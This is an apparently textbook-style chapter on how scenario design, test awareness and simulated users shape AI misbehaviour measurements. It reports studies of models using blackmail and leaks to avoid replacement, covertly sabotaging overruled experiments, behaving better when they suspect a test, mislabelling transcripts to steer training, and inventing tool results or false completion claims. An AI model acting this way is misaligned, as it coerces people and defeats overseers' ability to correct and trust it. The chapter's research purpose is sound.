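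## How scenario details and signs of testing change behaviour

That minimum holds only if the assistant behaves at work as it did in the simulation. It may behave differently, because a language model's information about its situation comes mainly from the text it receives, and in a simulation the researchers choose that text. Adding a threat, removing an option or using an obviously fictional company can change what the model does.

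### The parts of a scenario

The table splits the office scenario into seven parts. For each part, it gives one change that might make the assistant hide its mistake more often and one that might make it do so less often.

| Part | Might raise the rate | Might lower the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A salesperson's assistant | An auditor's assistant |
| Goal | Keep the client happy at all costs | Keep accurate records |
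| Pressure | The manager threatens to replace the assistant | The manager says mistakes are normal |
| Available actions | Admitting the mistake means filing a formal report | The assistant can recall the email |
| Information | The client has not opened the file | The manager can see what the assistant sent |
| Time limit | The client's meeting starts in two minutes | The manager wants an answer by tomorrow |
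| Length | The task continues for hours after the mistake | The task ends with the manager's question |

These directions are guesses, which experiments can prove wrong. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studied scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. Each of its 400 scenarios gives an agent a harmless task, such as auditing a bank's security. The researchers could add a long-term goal (making itself hard to replace), pressure (the bank will end its contract if it finds nothing), a hint about how to pursue the goal, or a notice about monitoring. With none of these, they recorded scheming in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points, while a long-term goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81%.

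Unexpectedly, the rate rose by about 5 points in each of three models when the agents read that someone was watching their actions but not their reasoning. With about 400 runs per condition, a rise of this size could be chance in any one model, but it appeared in all three.

The 22% to 32% baseline is less trustworthy than the comparisons. Ruan and colleagues used a language model as a judge to label the runs, and checked its labels against human ones. They report 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also called scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs that the judge flagged). These three figures can occur together only if the judge flagged every run in the check, including the 17% that humans labelled as not scheming. The check therefore gives no evidence that the judge can identify a run without scheming.

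Changing a character's name can affect a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and imitates the AI characters in its training data, many of which come from science fiction. Researchers often change names to produce variants that they expect to be equivalent, and this result casts doubt on that expectation.

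The length of a run matters partly because a longer run gives the assistant more opportunities to do something wrong. If the chance is 1% at each step, the assistant will do something wrong at least once in 1% of one-step runs but in about 39% of 50-step runs. A team comparing scenarios of different lengths should report the rate per opportunity as well as per run.

### Changing one detail at a time

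To measure a detail's effect, a team runs two versions of a scenario that differ only in that detail, with the same model, settings, tools and grader. But adding one detail can change other features of the prompt. For example, a threat from a manager also makes the prompt longer and more dramatic, so the comparison version should contain a harmless sentence of similar length.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The standard prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models *not* to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Its error rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt said that developers would instead penalise the "compliant"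 label, and to 27.8% when the prompt had no such sentence. Little more than that sentence changed between versions, and the transcripts and correct answers stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors with the standard prompt.

The 90 calls cover only 18 independent transcripts. A difference of 69 points is large enough to be credible even with so few, but Lynch and colleagues chose refusals on topics that Claude models tend to respond strongly to. The effect was much smaller in other developers' models, which might respond more strongly to different topics.

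In the same experiment, giving Mythos Preview the option to decline to label reduced its error rate in the standard version from 85.6% to 4.4%. Raising the output limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens increased Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 50.0% to 74.4%, because the lower limit had cut off some answers before they reached a label.

Details that carry no meaning can also change results. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) had language models play people who read one another's posts and update their opinions. Small changes of wording, and even extra spaces, affected how well the simulation matched established mathematical models of how opinions spread. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes, but a team can't assume so without testing.

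Wording adds variance to a comparison. Suppose that rewording a scenario without changing its meaning shifts the concealment rate with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the team compares one wording of a calm manager with one wording of an angry manager, the choice of wordings alone gives the difference in concealment rates a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, however many runs the team does. With ten wordings of each, this falls to about 2 points.

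### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The model plays Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company. It learns from emails that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with another system, and that Kyle is having an affair. Alex can send emails without approval, so it can threaten to expose him.

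The researchers varied two possible motives. In one version, Alex has an instruction to serve American interests, the company is moving away from that goal, and the replacement system shares the company's new priorities. In another, Alex has no such instruction and the replacement has the same priorities as Alex, so only the threat of replacement remains. They tested 16 models, with 100 runs of each model in each condition. These are some of the blackmail rates:

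| Model | Goal conflict and threat | Threat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

For Claude Opus 4 in the first condition, the 95% Wilson interval is about 90% to 98%, so 100 runs are plenty to show that it usually blackmails in this scenario. The same change can also affect models very differently. Removing the goal conflict lowered the blackmail rate by 10 points for Claude Opus 4 and by about 80 for GPT-4.1. But to remove the conflict, the researchers changed both Alex's instructions and the description of the replacement, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

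No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict, although the emails about the affair were still there. This control is strong evidence that the added motives caused the blackmail. In a separate scenario, a rival company asks Alex for confidential blueprints. Every model leaked the blueprints when there was a goal conflict but no threat of replacement, at rates from 4% to 100%.

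Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the blueprint scenario. It leaked in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, 57% when it was American interests, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. A study that used only one of these goals could have reported the leak as routine or rare, depending on the goal. In scenarios with both motives, telling the model not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information only reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaks from 96% to 75%.

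Several models mentioned the lack of time in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before acting. That doesn't prove the deadline mattered, because a model's written reasons may not reflect what produced its answer. Running the scenario with a deadline a week away would be a better test.

All these rates describe models from mid-2025, and later models do much better on the same scenarios. An independent follow-up, *From 8B to Frontier*, covered 22 models from nine developers and concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have substantially reduced the behaviour in their latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

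A low score on a test can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere when the model was trained on similar scenarios. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

New scenarios still produce failures. Lynch and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where each model had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs (95% interval about 34% to 74%). Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, partly because 20 runs are few and partly because they had refined the scenario against particular models,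 including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could use language, but researchers hadn't worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

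Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in scheming research: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that attributes human motives to models without good reason. They also distinguish what a system can do (*capability*) from what it tends to do (*propensity*). In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and then offered it an unethical way to do so. A model that takes that route may be following an emphatic instruction.

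Part of this criticism applies to the blackmail study. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often. They also closed off honest alternatives. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board is out of reach, and that his likely successors agree with him. The important facts also appear close together, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may create a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because details in a story are usually there for a reason. This resembles how Nim's trainers prompted him.

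The study counts outcomes over 100 runs and includes a control condition, which showed that the affair by itself was not enough to trigger blackmail. To test the "Chekhov's gun" explanation, researchers would need another control that keeps the threat and the goal conflict but hides the affair among hundreds of ordinary emails. Letting Alex reach a sympathetic board member would show how much the blackmail depends on the lack of alternatives.

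Anthropic defended the work as a search for early warnings. It knew of no such case in real use in 2025 and thought its exact scenarios unlikely, but it argued that similar situations would become more likely as companies gave agents more access and less supervision. Lynch and colleagues (2026) point to a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. This is only one case, but it makes coercion by an AI agent harder to dismiss as fiction.

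Anthropic's defence of artificial scenarios, like Mook's of artificial experiments, supports the claim that models can behave this way under pressure. It doesn't support an estimate of how often they would do so in real offices, and Anthropic doesn't treat its 96% figure as one. Summerfield and colleagues say they want more rigorous methods because they take the risk seriously. Lynch and colleagues now call for fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any developer, which would address the problem of tuning scenarios to particular models.

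### What realism ratings measure

One response to the charge of contrivance is to ask people how realistic the scenarios are. *Pressure Reveals Character* reports an overall realism score of 4.10 out of 5, based on 100 of its 904 scenarios with five human raters for each. That score averages five qualities:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Clarity of what the user wants | 4.35 |
| Importance for an AI to handle well | 4.23 |
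| Fit with the behaviour under test | 4.17 |
| Naturalness of the exchange | 3.91 |
| Likelihood in real AI use | 3.86 |

Only naturalness and likelihood measure realism in the ordinary sense, and they average about 3.9. The paper attributes the lower likelihood rating to the deliberate attacks it included to test the model's limits.

Ruan and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B score 200 of their scenarios, and the average was 3.21 out of 4. Qwen3-32B had also helped write the scenarios, so it was partly scoring its own work. Human raters who checked 40 of them scored the plausibility of the setting highly (3.83), but gave only 2.70 for whether the agent could complete the task and 2.93 for whether it had suitable tools. These low scores matter more than the average suggests, because an agent that can't finish its task may misbehave for that reason alone.

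A plausible scenario can still be far from typical. People judge plausibility by whether something could happen, so an office fire is plausible even though most offices never have one. Adding believable details can make a scenario feel more real while making it less common. If a scenario has five unrelated details, each true of half of all real cases, only about 3% of real cases have all five. To weight a scenario correctly, a team needs to know how often it occurs, which a realism rating doesn't measure.

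Selection can make the difference larger. Ruan and colleagues gave their test models a long-term goal and a hint, then kept a scenario only if at least one of the models schemed in it. The 3.21 therefore describes scenarios that look fairly realistic and have already produced scheming.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

A model may also notice signs of a test that human raters overlook or don't mind. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or detectable, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it three ways in OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

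For the first measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the complete record of a conversation or task and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. For the other measures, a monitoring model searched the tested model's chain of thought for statements that the tested model was being evaluated, and for *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how someone would check or score its work.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
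|---|---|---|
| A separate detector labels the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is being evaluated | 1.20–26.80% (tests for misbehaviour only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector's near-perfect score shows that the records contain enough clues to identify a test, but the tested model may not have noticed them. Nobody asked that model, and it had to act before the record was complete. Many of the clues were ordinary, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Some of the 5.38% of production conversations that the detector classified as tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

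The model's output mentioned a suspected test far less often than the detector could identify one. The model may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have registered the signs without writing about them. A chain of thought that never mentions testing is therefore weak evidence that the model took the situation as real.

To examine whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario that told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model said the situation was real 21.4% of the time, said it was a test 64.8% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

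That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into. Believing the situation is real might make blackmail more likely, or a run already heading towards blackmail might be more likely to include the statement that the situation is real. Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might produce higher blackmail rates, but cautions that a model's stated belief may not be its actual one.

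The notice itself had a clearer effect. The percentages correspond to about 59 blackmail cases in the "real" runs and 21 in the "test" runs. Even if every run without a verdict had ended in blackmail, the overall rate would be about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. Prompting the model to think about testing greatly reduced blackmail, though the notice may also have made it deliberate more carefully.

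Researchers get better evidence by directly changing a model's awareness of being tested. Lynch and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. The model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Awareness of the test therefore probably explains some of its good behaviour, provided the suppression didn't disrupt anything else.

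Test awareness doesn't always go with better behaviour. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that chance could easily produce.

If a model did use the signs that OpenAI's detector picked up, traditional tests could be badly misleading. Suppose a model hid 10% of its mistakes when the detector classified a conversation as real and none when the detector classified it as a test. The model would hide about 9.5% of its mistakes in production but at most 0.11% in traditional tests, or about one in 1,000 runs.

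Williams and colleagues found that replaying real conversations, which they use to forecast behaviour rates, removes most of this difference. On all three measures, rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of production rates.

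## How closely simulated results have matched real ones

A model may act differently in simulation than in real use even if it can't tell them apart, perhaps because a tool is missing or the simulated users are too polite. The direct check is to compare how often a behaviour occurs in each. Few studies have done this. The largest is by Williams and colleagues, who call their method of replaying real conversations *deployment simulation*.

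### How deployment simulation works

In full, the method has seven steps:

1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with its current model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and deletes the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. The candidate model, which the developer has not yet released, writes a new reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
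5. For each kind that the developer does track, a language model with a fixed grading prompt flags the replies that show it. The share of flagged replies is the forecast.
6. The developer freezes the forecasts and the grading prompts.
7. After release, it applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Each shortened conversation is a scenario, and the candidate model runs once on each, which is efficient when scenarios take almost no effort to obtain.

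The current model's earlier replies stay in the conversation, so the candidate may have to answer for mistakes it didn't make. For example, the current office assistant might have sent a client the wrong file just before the manager asks how the mailing went. If the candidate sends the wrong file less often, it will face this situation less often after its release than it did in the simulation. Letting the candidate take part in several turns might capture this difference, but Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they tried it in preliminary experiments.

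Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses a third of concealments both times, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release while both are a third too low.

### The GPT-5.4 forecast

The main test covered 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI's rules forbid or restrict, such as harassment, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their main analysis uses the later forecasts.

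These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
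| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a web search tool as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in invented tool results almost exactly. Claiming to have finished work, the category closest to the office assistant's hidden mistake, occurred in about one reply in 390, and the forecast was within 10% of that rate. The forecasts in the last two rows were far off.

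#### Predicting the direction of change

For a release decision, it helps to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions of this with those from OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which are real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. (OpenAI cautions that error rates on such a set do not represent average traffic.) Nine content categories had results from both methods over three releases, and in 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of at least that size.

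With only thirteen cases, the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at about 67% to 99% for the simulation and 29% to 77% for the difficult prompts. The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right. Three of the five concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts never drew this content out of any model, so they produced ties, which counted as wrong answers. This is a weakness of the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show which model is worse. It also means that the 54% includes cases where the prompts gave no prediction.

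Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change by comparing the candidate's simulated rate with the *simulated* rate of the model before it. Errors that affect both simulations equally then cancel. If a simulation always produces 40% too few cases of harassment, the comparison can still show whether harassment is rising, but a forecast of the rate itself will be 40% too low.

#### Predicting the rate

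Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Some error of this size is unavoidable. A behaviour with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 should appear about 10 times in 200,000 replies, but it could easily appear 6 or 15 times by chance.

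The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that reflects this will get a high correlation. Assuming that rates haven't changed since GPT-5.2 does about as well as the simulation. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

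Williams and colleagues had chosen this comparison in advance as their main test, and the simulation did not pass it. They scored each forecast by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies out of N. Lower scores are better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest score. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

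They calculated the p-value with a *sign-flip test*. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference in score would have been just as likely to have the opposite sign. The test therefore tries all 2²⁰ combinations of signs and counts how often the average difference favours the simulation at least as much as the observed average did. This happened in 66% of combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall gain.

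This does not prove that the two methods are equally good, because a few common behaviours largely determine the average, and the differences on two of them almost cancelled out. The simulation did much better on invented tool results and worse by a similar margin on facts that the model's reasoning contradicted.

The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI stresses the first group because large changes matter most, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly there, and nobody knows which categories belong to that group until after the release. Before the release, a developer can only see where the simulation's forecast differs from the old rate. It differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 8 categories, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction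 in 5 of them.

The simulation compared more favourably with difficult prompts, scoring better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues turned the prompt results into forecast rates by fitting a line in each category to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so these forecasts were not hard to beat. They also caution against treating the simulation's better score as confirmed, because they had corrected an error in the prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The simulation's March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either of the methods it was compared with.

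#### The 21-fold miss

The largest error was in *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast implied a fall of about 85%, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can currently rely on the method.

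Calculator hacking is also the main evidence for the automated audit. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release. A developer using the method at the time would have known about it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

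### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product faithfully, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own release. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

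forecast/real rate = (forecast/second simulated rate) × (second simulated rate/real rate)

The first part is the error from changed conversations, because it compares two simulations of GPT-5.4 in the same environment that differ only in their conversations. The second part is the environment error, because the model and release are the same and only the environment differs.

Because the parts multiply, they can cancel out. If the environment halves the rate of a behaviour and the old conversations happen to double it, the forecast will be exactly right, but only by coincidence, and the next forecast may be wrong.

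The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The changed conversations therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment explains the remaining factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the mismatch was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking also depends on a tool, so any difference in how the browser worked would affect it directly. The conversations are a less likely cause because they came from successive versions of one product a few months apart, and people probably asked for much the same things. Differences in the conversations could matter more if a release brought new features that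 people used in new ways.

The second simulation needs conversations recorded after the new model's release, so it can't correct the forecast for that release. But a developer can run the same check on its current model at any time. If a simulation of the current office assistant finds half as many hidden mistakes as the real logs contain, the developer knows before the next release that something in the environment is wrong.

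Real rates also vary over time, which a single forecast doesn't capture. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes were between releases. OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model during a release, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

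### Simulating the tools

Agents' actions are harder to replay than conversations. An agent might read a file, edit it, run a program and send the result to a server, and each step depends on the state of systems that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the imitator writes the response that the real tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI's own employees using a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. The imitator could have up to four aids:

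- the record of the original run, including any errors the tools returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

In a test of whether the simulated results looked real, another model saw the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulation used none of the four aids, and in 49.5% when it used all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

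This is a big improvement, but it shows only that one judge couldn't tell the endings apart. As with realistic scenarios, a convincing ending doesn't guarantee that the simulated behaviour rate matches the real one. A more direct check ran GPT-5.4 itself with the simulated tools, and its misbehaviour rates were close to those in the real records, roughly within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 appeared to misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but those figures are forecasts.

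The record of the original run is less helpful when the candidate does something the old model didn't do. If the old model never opened the payroll folder, the record doesn't show what is inside, so the imitator has to guess. A new kind of misbehaviour might appear in just these cases.

### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside a developer can't see its logs, but they can use public data such as WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting behaviour rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. When two models were compared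 using the WildChat rates, the one with the lower real rate of a behaviour was correctly identified 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the graders lost access to it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant.

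*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post by two of the same researchers, reports a larger comparison covering five models and 19 categories, so its figures differ. In it, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but too rough for most release decisions.

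The estimates were much worse for six categories connected with agents, such as inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors there averaged about 37 times those in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, since the average error over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6 times. Still, the pattern makes sense, because short chats offer few opportunities to misreport a long task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

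WildChat conversations did produce one agentic failure, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new behaviour if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with a language model judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. They suggest that both methods may be measuring ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, more than the rare and dangerous ones Petri looks for. They couldn't check either ranking against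 real use across all four developers, because no developer shares its production logs with the others.

Ordinary tests can also rank models usefully while getting the rates wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about how someone would score them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, although one might expect them to behave better when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

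### Simulated customers and human ones

Replayed conversations contain messages from real people, but many other simulations use a language model to play the user, as the office team does with its manager. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who asks an AI agent to change a flight or return an order. The agent has to follow company policy and update a database. It succeeds if its replies contain the required information and the database ends up in the correct state.

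Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether human customers would get the same results as simulated ones. They began by changing only the language model that played the customer. The same agent, based on GPT-4o, succeeded on 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another, a 9-point difference that would usually count as a clear gap between two agents.

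Next, the researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from none to all five. They chose three tasks from each of the six levels, so the simulated success rate across the 18 tasks averaged 50%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in the same tasks. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

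The small gap between those averages conceals larger ones that partly cancel. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such gaps in a *calibration error*:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The result for the American participants was 15.1 points.

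Some of this error would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer, because the study used the same five runs to set each task's level and to estimate its simulated success rate. A task that fails all five runs may have been unlucky. Suppose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Tasks with no successes in five runs then have an average true rate of 14%, and tasks with five successes average 86%. Under that assumption, perfect simulated customers would still produce a calibration error of about 9 points, more than half of what the study found. Luck of this kind can't easily explain the 39.0%, because the expected rate at that level would be 57%, though the 39.0% comes from only three tasks. A fresh set of simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the error is real.

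The differences between groups of people don't have this problem, since everyone drew tasks from the same pool. Each person had four conversations with the agent, which succeeded in 50.6% of those with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, with just 22 participants in the second group. The differences between countries were not significant. A single simulated customer can't match both American groups, so researchers studying "users" have to decide which users to represent and in what proportions.

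Failures with simulated and human customers also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of those with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The human customers more often misunderstood their instructions or left something out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend time on the wrong problems.

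A larger study found a more consistent direction of error. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 retail and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, this time based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of cases.

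The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. The simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers without being asked, and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The simulated manager in the office scenario might have similar habits. If it always asks about the mailing clearly and courteously, the team learns little about how the assistant responds to a terse message like "did this go out??".

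On task success alone, the best simulated customers were fairly close to real ones. By a similar calibration measure, the closest simulated customer differed from people by 9.6 points, while different groups of people differed from one another by 8.1. Simulated and real customers differed much more in how they talked. A simulated user may therefore be good enough for estimating how often an agent completes its task but a poor choice for studying how the agent reacts to an angry customer.

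Instructing simulated customers to act more like people has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the gaps by telling the model to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a fuller description of human habits and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. Of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those it scored as successes, they judged 33% failures or only partial successes. Either verdict can be wrong. A customer can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that breaks company policy, while the benchmark may fail an acceptable solution that its designers didn't think of. A team that uses an automatic score should know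 whether it measures user satisfaction or success by the benchmark's criteria.

The human customers in both studies were acting from written instructions about orders they had never placed, and they had no money at stake. The comparison shows how simulated customers differ from people playing the same role, and real customers may differ from both.

### A light that had not yet gone out

The result of a comparison can also depend on exactly what the researchers check, and when. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, tested smart-home commands in a simulator and then on real lights in a home, with a camera watching. The simulator passed all 240 trials. On the real lights, the number of failures depended on the definition of success:

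| Check | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| State as soon as the command returns | 240 |
| State reported by the software at the chosen moment | 20 |
| State seen by the camera at the chosen moment | 42 |
| State after the light has settled | 0 |

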